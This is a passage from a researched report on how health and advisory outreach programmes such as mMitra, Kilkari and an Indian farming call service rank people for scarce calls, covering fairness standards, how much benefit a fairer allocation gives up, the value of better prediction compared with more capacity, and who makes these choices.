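A programme also has to decide whether to judge fairness by who gets calls, how much each group gains from them, or how healthy each group ends up. In the two-group example, maximin gives both calls to group 1 because it is applied to final outcomes. If it were applied to gains, it would give each group one call, because otherwise one group would gain nothing.

The table applies the main standards to the example of 300 women, half poorer and half richer. It assumes that staff call kind P before kind L within each group. Without calls, 93 poorer women and 72 richer women would drop out.

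| Standard | Calls to poorer women | Dropouts, poorer women | Dropouts, richer women | Gap | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-benefit rule, and Nash welfare for the number who stay | 40 | 83 | 57 | 26 | 25 |
| Equal shares of calls | 50 | 82.5 | 59.5 | 23 | 23 |
| Equal opportunity | 53 | 82.3 | 60.4 | 22 | 22.3 |
| Maximin for gains | 57 | 82.2 | 61.2 | 21 | 21.7 |
| Maximin for the number who stay | 100 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 13 |

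Moving from the top row to the bottom narrows the gap by 18 dropouts, but only three of those are poorer women who no longer drop out. The other 15 are richer women who drop out but would have stayed if staff had called them. All 40 persuadable poorer women get a call in every row, so extra calls to poorer women do little. Giving poorer women's dropouts extra weight wouldn't change who gets called unless the weight was more than five. Someone who cares about the gap itself might still prefer the bottom row, but wanting to help poorer women is a weak reason to choose it.

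A programme can control and check who gets calls, which is the case for judging fairness by them. Health gains show what the programme itself achieves, but equal gains leave existing inequalities unchanged. People care most about final health, but it also depends on income, clinics and families, which a phone call can't do much about. A programme that aimed for equal health might give all its calls to one group and still not achieve it.

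Better predictions for a group don't guarantee better health either. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to test feverish young children for a urinary infection. The 2022 version stopped using race and came closer to equal opportunity between Black children and others. Anderson and colleagues estimated how the children would fare after testing and treatment, and concluded that the gap in outcomes had not improved significantly.

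The study is weak evidence that equal opportunity failed to improve outcomes. The estimated gap fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068 on a scale where the average was about 0.95. The reported p-value for the change is 0.44, but the reported standard deviation implies about 0.002. The outcome scores were also based on what an insurer or family might pay, a rough measure of a child's health. The study is still a good reason to check outcomes separately.

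### Which groups to compare

The choice of groups can matter as much as the choice of standard. If a programme grouped the 300 women by kind instead of income, maximin would call all 100 women of kind L, because 85% of them would drop out even after a call. The highest-risk rule would choose the same women, and calling them prevents only 5 dropouts. Groups based on schooling, income or language are usually better, because they describe disadvantages that people think a programme should take into account.

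How the groups are defined also affects the allocation. Merging two groups makes maximin easier to satisfy, because a badly off group may no longer be counted separately. Splitting a group at random shouldn't change the allocation, but under unadjusted Nash welfare it can get the group more calls, because its outcome then appears twice in the product. Bachmat and Livni Navon chose their size weights to prevent this.

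Women also belong to several groups at once. Suppose there are 400 women, 100 in each combination of schooling and income, and staff can make 100 calls.

| | Poorer | Richer | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schooling | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Some schooling | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total calls | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Women with and without schooling get equal shares of the calls, and so do poorer and richer women. But poorer women with no schooling, who are probably the most disadvantaged, get none.

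Treating every combination as its own group would prevent this but produce very small groups. Four levels of schooling, four income bands and three languages make 48 combinations. About 560 women with no schooling join mMitra each month, or about 47 for each combination of income and language. With one call for every five women, each of these groups would get about nine calls a month, far too few to estimate how much a call helps them.

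Killian and colleagues' method and Bachmat and Livni Navon's both put each person in exactly one group. Calibration is easier to extend to overlapping groups, and researchers have developed methods that calibrate scores for many of them at once. Kim and colleagues' approach also allows overlap, because each age bracket and each education bracket can have its own outcome in the formula. A woman counts once in her age bracket and again in her education bracket. If the outcomes are averages, a woman in a small bracket counts for more than a woman in a large one, and the programme would have to decide whether it wanted that.

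## How much total benefit does a more equal allocation give up?

In simulations, maximin and Nash welfare made outcomes several times more equal between groups, usually while giving up less than 15% of the total benefit. Maximin can give up far more when a badly off group hardly responds to calls. The estimates also draw on past records, but no fairness-constrained ranking seems to have been tested in a live health programme.

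### Dividing the calls before ranking the women

Killian and colleagues allocate calls in two steps. A program first divides the week's calls between groups, such as women with and without schooling. It then ranks the women within each group by Whittle index, and staff work down each list until that group's calls run out. A woman competes only with others in her group, so the fairness objective affects only how many calls each group gets.

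To divide the calls, the program has to know what each group would achieve with any given number of them. Calculating this exactly is as hard as the original problem, so Killian and colleagues estimate it. They subtract a penalty from a woman's score for each call she receives, set halfway between the index of the last woman on the list and that of the first woman left off it. They calculate the best score each woman in the group could reach after these penalties, add up the scores, and then add back the penalty multiplied by the group's total number of calls.

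The estimate is never lower than what the group could achieve, but the proof allows it to be much higher. For 100 identical women, 20 calls a week and 20 weeks, the proof guarantees only that the estimate is at most 1,600 points too high, and the women could score at most 2,000. Trust in the estimate therefore depends on how well it works in simulations.

For maximin, the program uses a procedure called water-filling:

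1. Estimate each group's average outcome with no calls.
2. Give one weekly call to the group with the lowest average.
3. Estimate that group's average again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no calls are left.

If the estimates are right and an extra call never makes a group worse off, no other division leaves the worst-off group better off.

Under Nash welfare, each call goes to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest percentage. The correction for group size copies women in the smaller groups. It assumes that doubling both a group's size and its number of calls would roughly double its score. Killian and colleagues did not prove this, but it held well in all their simulations.

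Singh and colleagues instead keep a single list and train the model with their penalty for an unrepresentative selection. In its usual form, the penalty is

the sum over groups of (share of selected women) × log(share of selected women / share of enrolled women).

The penalty is zero when the shares match. The first results, on past records, suggested that it could make the selection more representative without making it less effective. But the penalty also applies when a disadvantaged group gets more than its share, as women with no schooling did under SAHELI. They received double their share of the calls, which gives a penalty of about 0.010, compared with 0.004 if they had received half their share.

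### When calls don't help everyone

Killian and colleagues designed one simulation, with 100 people in five groups, to expose the weaknesses of each objective. Without calls, groups A, B and C are engaged only 5% to 7% of the time, but most people in them engage after a call. Groups D and E, with 45 people between them, are engaged 40% of the time whether or not anyone calls.

The table shows roughly how many of the 100 people would be engaged in a typical week. These are long-run averages calculated from the published probabilities, and the Nash welfare calculation weights groups by size. With no calls, about 21 people would be engaged.

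| Calls a week | Highest total | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.7 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 40.0 |
| 33 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 40.0 |

About 17 calls a week are enough to bring groups A, B and C up to 40%. Groups D and E are then the lowest, so water-filling gives them every further call, even though no number of calls would raise their outcome. Nash welfare gives them no calls for that reason.

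Group C has only five people. With 20 calls a week and no fairness rule, it gets no calls and 5% of its members are engaged. Nash welfare raises that share to about 36%, while total benefit falls by only about 1%. In the published simulations, Nash welfare and maximin also reduced total benefit only slightly at 20 calls, and maximin reduced it more at 33. Nash welfare without the correction for group size gave group C too many calls.

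At 33 calls, maximin gives up 28% of total engagement but 45% of the engagement the calls could have added. The first figure is smaller because the total includes many people who would be engaged without a call. A programme deciding how to use its staff should look at the second figure.

### Simulated mothers and patients

The simulation closest to mMitra has 200 mothers and 60 calls a round. Killian and colleagues divided the mothers into three groups by how well they respond to calls. A call moves a wavering mother into the most engaged state 75% of the time in one group, 40% in another and 25% in the third. The researchers ran the simulation three times, with a different group making up 60% of the mothers each time.

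The fair rules lost at most 15% of the total score and made the groups two to four times more equal, as measured by the Gini index. This index is 0 when all groups have the same average outcome and rises towards 1 as they become more unequal. Ratios of the index can make small changes look large. For example, moving two groups from scores of 50 and 52 to 50.5 and 51 would count as a fourfold improvement.

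The mothers' probabilities were assumed, not estimated from ARMMAN's records. Staff could call 30% of the mothers in each round, compared with about 3% a week in the 2021 mMitra pilot. The groups differed only in how they responded to calls, whereas a real programme would compare groups by schooling or income, and mothers within each of those groups may respond in many different ways.

The diabetes simulation used more real data. It has 300 patients in six groups by age and sex, and a care team that can contact 75 of them a month. The score can count healthy blood sugar, staying in the programme, or a mixture of both. When it counted only blood sugar, or both equally, the highest-total rule, maximin and Nash welfare produced almost the same total. Maximin made outcomes 1.5 times more equal in one case and 2.5 times in the other.

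Killian and colleagues used insurance claims for about 35,000 Americans with diabetes to estimate how blood sugar changes without the programme. In a given month, about 7.5% of those with high blood sugar would reach a healthy level. They took dropout rates of about 10% a month from a national diabetes prevention programme that mostly met in person. They had no public data on how much a contact helps, so they assumed that responding to one raises a patient's monthly chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25% at ages 30 to 44, 50% at 45 to 54 and 75% at 55 to 64. How much total benefit a more equal allocation gives up depends mainly on these assumed differences in benefit between age groups.

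Killian, Jain and colleagues (2024) reran the diabetes model in *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes*, with up to 600 patients who joined over the first five months. In the main comparison, staff could contact a tenth of them each month. After a year, maximin had made outcomes nearly four times more equal but slightly reduced the number of patients with healthy blood sugar. When the researchers changed one group so that contacts barely helped it, maximin gave that group too many contacts and the others did worse. Nash welfare did as well as the highest-total rule and was also more equal.

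The researchers also measured the staff time each rule needed. Getting 200 of 300 patients to a healthy level took about 30 contacts a month under the highest-total rule and Nash welfare, and about 45 under maximin. Maximin needed 50% more contacts, even though its loss seemed slight when every rule had the same number, because each extra contact achieves less than the one before. Simple rules that contacted only patients with high blood sugar, which the researchers treated as usual practice, needed up to 100 contacts a month, so both fair rules were still much better.

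### Calls to Indian farmers

The best evidence from real behaviour comes from outside health. *Targeting, Personalization, and Engagement in an Agricultural Advisory Service* (Athey, Cole and colleagues, 2024) studied a service that sends recorded farming advice by phone to more than a million farmers in an eastern Indian state. Every farmer gets the calls, but the service can call only a limited number of farmers in any one hour, so the hours when people are most likely to answer are scarce.

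In October and November 2021, the researchers randomly assigned most farmers to one of 91 hours in the week. They used the results to predict when each farmer would answer, and a program then assigned hours to get the most answers within the hourly limit. Women made up 18% of the farmers, and 29% of women answered the first call, compared with 32% of men. Men and women tend to answer at the same times, so a program that counts every answer equally could give many of the best hours to men.

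The researchers then counted women's answers more heavily than men's. The table shows the estimates for 600,000 farmers, with a limit of 10,000 calls an hour. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Weight on a woman's answer compared with a man's | Women who answer | Men who answer | Gap (points) | Farmers who answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 27.9% | 32.2% | 4.3 | 188,500 |
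| Equal | 29.0% | 32.1% | 3.0 | 189,100 |
| 10 times | 30.2% | 31.7% | 1.5 | 188,500 |
| 20 times | 30.3% | 31.7% | 1.3 | 188,500 |

Counting women's answers 20 times as heavily as men's reaches 1,426 more women and 1,968 fewer men than equal weights do. This reduces the gap between women and men by more than half and the total by about 0.3%.

This is a worthwhile trade-off if the estimates are right, but they are uncertain. The researchers did not use the weighted plan. As with the student reminders, they estimated its results from the people whose random assignment happened to match it, here only about one farmer in 91. For a similar comparison, they report a 2.35-point rise in women's answers with a standard error of 0.98 points, so the 1.3-point rise in the table could easily be chance.

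The study's headline claim that weighting could close about 80% of the gender gap also comes from that 2.35-point rise. In that comparison, the hourly limit also more than doubled. Men's answers rose by 0.6 points, so the gap fell by about 1.7 points, or a little under 60%.

The researchers predicted that the plan they put into use, which gave men and women equal weight, would raise the share of farmers answering the first call by 2.6 points, but it raised the share by only 0.4. Women gained 0.7 points and men 0.3, although this difference could be due to chance. Farmers' habits probably changed between the weeks that supplied the data and the week of the test. In a newer version of the study, Athey, Cole and colleagues (2026) again found that real gains were much smaller than predicted, and they developed a method that allows for such changes. If the benefits of a weighted plan shrank as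 much, it would reach far fewer extra women than the table's estimates.

The trade also gave up little because choosing the call times had little benefit to begin with. With the limit of 10,000 calls an hour and equal weights, about 31.5% of farmers would answer, compared with about 31% at random times. A man who loses a good hour still gets his call at another time, whereas a mother who loses her place on SAHELI's list gets no service call that week.

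### Why the loss is often small

The loss from moving calls between groups is

calls moved × (average benefit of the calls taken away − average benefit of the calls given instead).

If a programme reassigns its least productive calls first, moving a tenth of all its calls loses at most a tenth of the benefit, as long as the new calls do no harm. In the example of 300 women, equal shares moved 10 of the 100 calls and lost 8% of the prevented dropouts, while maximin moved 60 calls and lost 48%. Favouring a small group therefore gives up little of the benefit. Giving women with no schooling twice their share of mMitra's 1,000 weekly calls moves 28 calls and could lose at most 2.8% of the benefit.

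The loss is smaller still when groups respond similarly to calls. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* covers the extreme case in which everyone responds identically. A planner can then find the fair allocation by maximising total benefit, provided that the rule treats people in the same situation alike. Group averages can hide this similarity, because the programme calls only the women near the top of each group's list. Women with little schooling may gain less from calls on average, but those who are called may gain as much as anyone.

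In the five-group example, Nash welfare gave up about 16% of the benefit the calls could add at 10 calls a week, and almost nothing at 33. When calls are very scarce, each one moved comes from somebody who would have gained a lot, but with more calls the programme has already reached those people. Maximin, by contrast, gave up more as capacity grew, because the extra calls went to people they couldn't help. At mMitra's capacity of 3% a week, Nash welfare could give up more than it did in the simulations.

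Guaranteeing everyone a minimum chance of a call can also give up a lot of benefit when calls are scarce. A minimum of 1% a week would have taken about a third of the calls in the 2021 pilot. If a call chosen by the ranking adds 0.3 weeks of listening and a call to a woman drawn at random adds 0.1, the guarantee would give up about 23% of the benefit. If a random call adds 0.2 weeks, it would give up about 11%. Herlihy and colleagues found that ProbFair kept most of the benefit in simulations of patients using breathing machines for sleep apnoea and in artificial data.

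### When the estimates are wrong

Noisy predictions can make a more equal allocation seem to give up more benefit than it does. The predicted loss depends on the predicted differences in how much each woman would gain from calls, and models tend to exaggerate these differences. If mMitra's model exaggerated them as much as the student-aid model did, a division of calls that seemed to give up 100 weeks of listening would give up 55 to 79. If a model's ranking is no better than chance, moving calls to lower-ranked women loses no benefit.

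Errors can also send the extra calls to the wrong group. Suppose four groups are equally well off, and the programme's estimate of each group's average outcome has a standard error of five percentage points. The lowest of the four estimates will typically be about five points too low, and maximin will give that group extra calls. Small groups are more likely to be picked by mistake because their estimates are noisier. This error would matter less under Nash welfare, which gives a group more calls only if the calls are expected to help.

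Killian and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the planner knew everyone's probabilities, which mMitra's planners don't. Verma and colleagues therefore used decision-focused learning to train the predictive model together with the division of calls between groups. On artificial data and large real datasets, including public health data, this made allocations much more equal with little loss of total benefit.

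When a programme learns from its own calls, the women it calls early, before it has learned much, are likely to gain less than those it calls later. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) analyses this inequality by comparing the expected benefit in each round. The more priority a programme gives to women in the worst rounds, the less freely it can experiment on early participants to help later ones.

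### No live test in a health programme

All tests of these methods in health have used simulations or past records. The 2024 diabetes paper and Verily, the health technology company that worked on the method, both say it still needs research in a real-world setting. SAHELI did reach a larger share of women with no schooling, but it had no fairness constraint, so it doesn't show how much total benefit would be lost by adding one.

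A live test could show a better or worse trade-off than the simulations predict. The farmers' plan achieved about a sixth of its predicted gain, so a fair ranking may also give up much less benefit than predicted. But the fairness constraint could also help the worse-off group less than predicted, especially if its members are harder to reach. In mMitra, calls moved to women who share a phone might go unanswered more often, and no published simulation includes that.

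## When do more callers or better-timed messages beat a better ranking?

More callers usually help more than a better ranking when a programme already ranks people reasonably well and can call only a small share of those who would benefit. This conclusion comes mainly from mathematical models and depends on what each option costs. Better-timed messages can help without anyone ranking the women, but in the one published field trial in Kilkari, they raised the share of calls answered by only 1.5 percentage points.

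### What a slightly better model is worth

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared the gain from slightly better predictions with the gain from slightly more capacity. Suppose staff can call a share α of the women enrolled. A call adds μ weeks of listening on average, and the benefit varies between women with a standard deviation of σ. The model explains a share γ² of that variation, so γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. If the benefits follow a bell curve and staff call the women with the highest predictions, then

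listening added per enrolled woman = αμ + γσh,

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. The first term is what calls to women drawn at random would add, and the second is what the ranking adds.

The table applies this to an invented programme with 10,000 women and 300 calls a week, so α is 3% and h is 0.068. The average benefit μ is 0.1 weeks, σ is 0.3 and γ is 0.30. Each ranked call then adds about 0.3 weeks, close to the estimate for decision-focused learning in the 2022 mMitra trial.

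| | Calls | Weeks of listening added |
|---|---|---|
| Names drawn at random | 300 | 30 |
| Ranked by the model (γ = 0.30) | 300 | 91 |
| Slightly better model (γ = 0.31) | 300 | 93 |
| Much better model (γ = 0.40) | 300 | 112 |
| Same model, 100 more calls | 400 | 118 |
| Same model, each call adds 0.1 weeks more | 300 | 121 |

Raising α by 0.01, which means 100 more calls, adds 26 weeks. Raising γ by 0.01 adds two. Perdomo calls the ratio between these gains the prediction-access ratio and shows that, when capacity is scarce, it is roughly

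γ / α.

Here that estimate is 10, and the exact figure is about 13, so the programme should buy the extra calls unless they cost more than about 13 times as much as improving the model.

The ratio overstates the advantage of hiring because it compares steps of very different sizes. Going from 3% to 4% capacity means hiring a third more callers, while raising γ from 0.30 to 0.31 is a tiny improvement in the model. If γ also rose by a third, to 0.40, the gain would be 20 weeks, compared with 26 from the extra callers. But the model would then have to explain 16% of the variation in benefit instead of 9%, which may be hard.

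The formula also shows that having a ranking helps. Staff calling women at random would need about 910 calls to add the 91 weeks that 300 ranked calls add. The first improvements in a model add the most because the gain depends on γ, the square root of the variation explained. Going from explaining none of the variation to explaining 1% adds as much as going from 25% to 36%.

Another option, in the last row of the table, is to make each call more useful. Many reminder calls in the English hospital pilot were too brief to help, so the pilot might have gained more from training its callers than from hiring more of them or improving its list.

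Perdomo's result assumes that most people gain from the help, and that the planner knows what each option costs and has enough data to learn exactly how benefit depends on the facts it records. mMitra doesn't meet the last condition, because staff call so few women that estimates of benefit are poor. The bell curve is also a rough fit. With the numbers in the table, it implies that a call would reduce listening for 37% of women, which is unlikely.

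### Finding the people in greatest need

A programme may put reaching people in need ahead of total benefit. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) therefore measures success as the share of the worst-off people that staff reach. In its model, better prediction matters most when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and there are just enough places for everyone in need.

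Between these extremes, adding capacity usually helps more than improving predictions. When the model explains 15% to 85% of the variation in outcomes, 3% to 50% of the population is in need, and there are no more places than people in need, adding one percentage point of capacity reaches at least as many people in need as explaining one more percentage point of the variation. The proof assumes that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves.

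Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, which need not follow such tidy curves. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. Using the model, an employment office that could see 10% of jobseekers would find 28% of these long spells, and one that could see 25% would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, it would have to see about 40% of jobseekers.

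The researchers also tried a decision tree with only four levels of questions, simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. The share of long spells found fell by 1% to 8%, depending on capacity. An office could make up for this by seeing a few more people, and its staff could understand and explain the rule.

This way of counting has the same weakness as the highest-risk rule, because it ignores whether the office can help the people it finds. It also treats seeing somebody who didn't need help as if it does no harm beyond using up a place.

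The answer can also depend on what the programme values. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. It cost $13 to survey a household so that a model could estimate its poverty, and each payment was $100. They started with a programme that had surveyed 20% of households and could pay 5%.

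A percentage point of extra capacity increased the number of poor households paid far more than a percentage point of extra surveys did. But it also cost about eight times as much, which cancelled out the advantage, so by this measure the programme was already spending its money efficiently. When money that reached the very poorest was given more weight, the programme did better by paying fewer households and surveying more, even though the data and prices were the same.

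Collecting more information can also take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a programme that can either help people now or wait and learn more about who needs help. Waiting can do more harm than good when inequality is high, and the case for acting early is stronger when the budget is large. In mMitra, a model that needs two months of listening records may predict better than one that uses only enrolment details, but some women will have stopped listening by the time it can rank them.

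### Choosing places instead of people

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, asked when a programme could do without individual predictions. In their model, help is partly wasted on people who are already doing well. A programme can spend part of its budget predicting how well each person is doing and then help the worst-off, or it can spend the whole budget on the neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals with the fewest well-off people.

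In the simplest version, a share ρ of all people are well off, and this share varies evenly between neighbourhoods, from ρ(1 − g) to ρ(1 + g). A larger g means more inequality between neighbourhoods. If B is the budget, C is the cost of helping everyone and p is the price of prediction, choosing neighbourhoods does at least as well whenever

p / B ≥ ρ(1 − g(1 − B / C)).

Suppose that 30% of people are well off and the budget covers 3% of the population. If the share who are well off ranges from 6% to 54% across neighbourhoods, choosing neighbourhoods is at least as good as using even perfect individual predictions once prediction takes 7% of the budget. If the share ranges only from 24% to 36%, prediction would have to take 24% of the budget for this to be true.

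Shirali and colleagues illustrated this with household incomes in American school districts, assuming that prediction took a fifth of the budget. Choosing districts did better than choosing individual pupils around Los Angeles and in New York, where districts differ a lot, but worse in Utah, where districts are more alike.

These results need three further assumptions:

- The programme already knows how each neighbourhood is doing, or can find out cheaply.
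- In the versions where neighbourhoods do best, local staff can mostly avoid helping the people who need it least.
- People who are worse off gain at least as much from help as people who are better off.

The last assumption often fails in outreach, as the Camden trial and the student-aid experiment suggest. mMitra also already holds the records it needs and can rank everyone on a small server. ARMMAN would therefore save little by choosing neighbourhoods instead of individual women, and its staff would use calls on women who already listen regularly. SAHELI is a compromise between the two approaches, because it gives the same priority to all the women in a cluster who are in the same state.

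Evidence from real programmes is mixed. In one study cited by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, outreach to prevent evictions did much better when it targeted individuals rather than neighbourhoods. In another, Wisconsin's school dropout warning system could have achieved much of its value without predicting each pupil's risk.

### Ringing every woman at a better time

Kilkari rings each woman at random times, trying up to nine times to deliver each weekly message. In *Learning to Call*, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues (2025) tested an algorithm that learns when each woman tends to answer. The algorithm needs no health workers and doesn't choose between women, since all of them still get their message.

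The program divides the day into seven two-hour slots between 6:45 a.m. and 8:45 p.m. A woman's own record is too short to show her best slot, so the program also uses the records of women who seem to behave like her. This method assumes that a few common patterns, such as answering mostly in the evening, explain most of the differences in when women answer. The program then estimates how likely a woman is to answer in slots when she has not been called.

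The trial took place in two districts of Odisha in January and February 2025. For three weeks, every woman got calls at random times. For the next two weeks, the program chose the call times for a randomly selected group. The analysis covered 6,490 women in that group and 6,416 in the control group, so the "6,500 participants" in the paper's summary are about half of the women studied.

| Share of call attempts answered | Program's group | Control group | Difference (points) |
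|---|---|---|---|
| First three weeks, random times for everyone | 47.0% | 46.5% | 0.5 |
| Next two weeks | 46.3% | 44.8% | 1.5 |

The later difference has a p-value of 0.0006, but that probably overstates the certainty because the test appears to treat every call as independent. Some women nearly always answer, and others hardly ever do. The program's group was also slightly ahead before the program started. Subtracting that early gap leaves a gain of about one point, with a p-value of roughly 0.07 even when calls are treated as independent.

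Dasgupta and colleagues also left out women who dropped out of Kilkari after the first three weeks. If better timing kept some women who seldom answer from dropping out, this exclusion would make better timing look less effective than it was. If the two groups lost different kinds of women for other reasons, the bias could go either way.

The trial suggests that learning from other women is useful. The researchers estimated that if the program had simply called each woman in the slot in which she had answered most often during the first three weeks, women would have answered 43.6% of calls, a lower share than with calls at random times.

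A higher answer rate doesn't necessarily mean that more women hear the messages, because a woman who misses the first call can still get her message by answering the second. Better timing may mostly reduce repeat calls. If the 1.5-point gain held across Kilkari's 4.3 million users, and 77% of them answered each week, the service would need about 240,000 (3%) fewer call attempts a week.

The trial's best evidence on whether the program reached more women is the share who answered no calls in the two weeks, which was 6.6% in the program's group and 7.0% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't measure how long women listened or whether their health improved.

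### One pilot or two?

*Making every call count*, by Tambe and Taneja, describes a pilot with about 17,500 Kilkari participants in Odisha, in which answer rates rose by up to 12% in certain time slots. This is probably the same study as the published trial, which also took place in Odisha, used the same kind of program, and found an 11.6% improvement in its best slot. The 17,500 may include women whom the researchers later excluded. If so, they excluded about a quarter of the participants. No published account confirms this, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

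The 12% is a relative increase, from 32.2% to 36.0%, in the best of seven time slots (4:45 to 6:45 p.m.), and it excludes the women who answered the most and the fewest calls. Over all calls in the trial, the relative increase was about 3%.

The gain from better-timed calls may be larger for people who seldom answer. PxD's *Odisha Ama Krushi Call-time Customization* reports that the call-timing plan for Indian farmers raised answer rates by 1.7 percentage points overall and by 3.2 points among farmers who had answered less than the typical farmer. The overall gain is larger than the 0.4-point rise in answers to the first call, perhaps because it includes repeat attempts.

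If the same were true in Kilkari, better timing would help the women who miss messages most often, but without demographic data nobody could tell whether it helped poorer women.

Better timing doesn't remove rationing entirely either, because call slots at the most popular hours can be scarce, as they were for the farmers. In the trial, the program spread its calls fairly evenly over the day, which would be harder to do for millions of women.

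### Cheaper kinds of contact

A programme can also increase capacity by adding contacts that cost less than a call from a health worker. Lalan and colleagues designed CHAHAK to distribute several kinds of help among Kilkari's subscribers, so that a woman who doesn't get the scarcest kind might still get another. The system's main aim is to reach women before Kilkari automatically drops them for not listening.

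CHAHAK still ranks women, but it uses a longer record of each woman's listening because SAHELI's assumption that only her current state matters worked badly for Kilkari. The researchers tested CHAHAK on data from Odisha and had not put it into use when they published the paper in 2024.

In 2023, ARMMAN also tried sending Kilkari's content over WhatsApp in Jharkhand and Haryana. It found that videos worked well and that women needed content in their own dialects. WhatsApp could reach many women at little cost, but not those without a smartphone, who are probably poorer on average.

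Software can also take over some of the conversation. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) describes PROMPTS, a text service run by the non-profit Jacaranda Health for patients at public clinics in 24 Kenyan counties. Nurses used to answer the questions one by one, but the number has grown from fewer than 100 a day to 15,000. An AI program now interprets the questions, identifies the most urgent and flags women who may need immediate care. This lets a few nurses serve far more women, but it also makes the ranking matter more, because a mistake could delay help for a woman in danger. PROMPTS also helps only women who write in, whereas mMitra's service calls are for women who have stopped engaging.

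### Why a better ranking may still be worth buying

Extra callers cost money every year, while a programme pays for much of the work on a model only once. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues left this difference for later research. Suppose that raising γ from 0.30 to 0.40 in the invented programme above costs as much as 10,000 calls, plus 1,000 calls a year for maintenance. In the first year, spending the same money on extra staff would add nearly three times as much listening as the better model. The model would overtake the extra staff in total listening after a little more than three years. With 100,000 women instead of 10,000, it would do so after about three months, because the same model can rank any number of women.

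Charities can easily underestimate the cost of a model. Google's researchers worked on mMitra's system for free, so ARMMAN's costs are a poor guide to what another charity would pay. Models also need new data and repairs, as ARMMAN found when a change to its database spoiled the results.

More calls may achieve little if they go to the wrong women, which is another argument for ranking. In the 2021 mMitra study, calling women in order of enrolment had no detectable effect on listening. But the published p-value is consistent with a gain of about 0.4 weeks per call, as large as the estimate for the ranked calls, so the study doesn't show that unranked calls are useless.

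A programme with a ranking would also give its extra calls to the next women on the list, not to women chosen at random. In the invented programme, the extra 100 calls add 0.26 weeks each, compared with an average of 0.30 for the first 300. Each call adds less as staff work further down the list, which may be why the benefit in the 2022 mMitra trial was clear only for the early calls. At mMitra's usual capacity of about 3% a week, staff are much nearer the top of the list than they were by the end of that trial, so more calls would probably still be worthwhile.

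## Who decides whom to call, and what rules bind them?

In mMitra, ARMMAN and Google's researchers chose what the ranking rewards and which women it can include. The mothers had no part in those choices, and a woman the model doesn't select has no practical way to find out. India's data-protection law doesn't clearly entitle her to know, nor would the American rule on health algorithms if she lived in the United States. The EU AI Act may give patients that right in some public programmes in Europe.

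### Choices that data can't settle

A computer can search for the list of people to call that would increase listening the most, but someone must first decide that listening is the goal. Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, and Verma and colleagues describe how people made this and similar decisions in mMitra.

| Question | What they chose | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
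| What kind of contact? | Live calls, after trials of text messages | ARMMAN |
| What outcome should calls raise? | Listening to one message a week for more than 30 seconds | ARMMAN, with the researchers |
| Whom should the calls favour? | Women with lower incomes and less schooling | ARMMAN |
| Who is eligible? | Women who have listened in the past six weeks | The researchers, after talks with ARMMAN |
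| How often can staff call one woman? | At least 3 weeks apart, then 12, and later only once | ARMMAN and the researchers |

The chosen outcome leaves out some of the calls that staff valued most. One health worker reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth and who was still receiving mMitra's messages. Others reached women who had miscarried. The workers offered sympathy and stopped the messages, but these calls don't count toward the model's objective because nobody listens to messages afterwards.

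The eligibility rule partly protects the health workers who make the calls. Staff agreed that women who seldom answered were important to reach, but health workers lost motivation when nobody picked up. "Today, none of my calls are connecting!" one complained. Ismail and colleagues report that the compromise in 2022 was to leave out women who had never answered a call. The SAHELI paper and the 2023–24 trial each used a different limit for who counted as reachable.

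ARMMAN was more cautious about the automated messages. Stopping them for inactive numbers would have saved money, but staff worried about cutting off women who wanted the advice and couldn't get to the phone, so they kept sending messages to everyone who had not opted out. Kilkari, by contrast, automatically drops people who listen too little.

Staff at both organisations wanted a fair model, by which they meant one that favoured marginalised women, but they never defined what it would look like. They tried to make each version fairer than the last. ARMMAN was due to take over the model, and Ismail and colleagues note that it was hard to judge when the model would be "fair enough". Without a target, such as a minimum share of calls for women with no schooling, nobody could have shown that a version was not fair enough.

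The data on income were also poor. Most of the health workers who enrolled women in hospitals didn't ask about income. They estimated it from the husband's job, and sometimes guessed from the woman's schooling or the family's phone. Both the model and the check of SAHELI's calls by income used these estimates, so that check is less reliable than the one by schooling. ARMMAN has since redesigned its form to ask for the husband's occupation.

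### The work behind each call

Ismail, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and colleagues studied the deployment for six weeks between July and September 2022. They held 24 interviews and two group discussions, and spent about 90 hours observing work in ARMMAN's call centre, in government hospitals and on home visits. Their participants were 32 people at ARMMAN and four at Google. The paper uses invented names for the programme and both organisations, but two of its four authors worked for ARMMAN and Google.

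Health workers still had to work out how to reach the women on the list. According to the leader of the call-centre team, husbands answered about 40% of the calls. The health worker then had to find out when the husband would be home and reschedule the messages for that time, or persuade him to record them for his wife. Around the ninth month of pregnancy, many women go to their parents' home to give birth and leave the phone behind, so the worker would ask for another number.

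The model lacked much of this knowledge. Its record of a woman who stopped listening looked the same whether she had lost interest, moved to her parents' home or lost the baby. Google's developers planned to add the outcomes of past calls to the next version.

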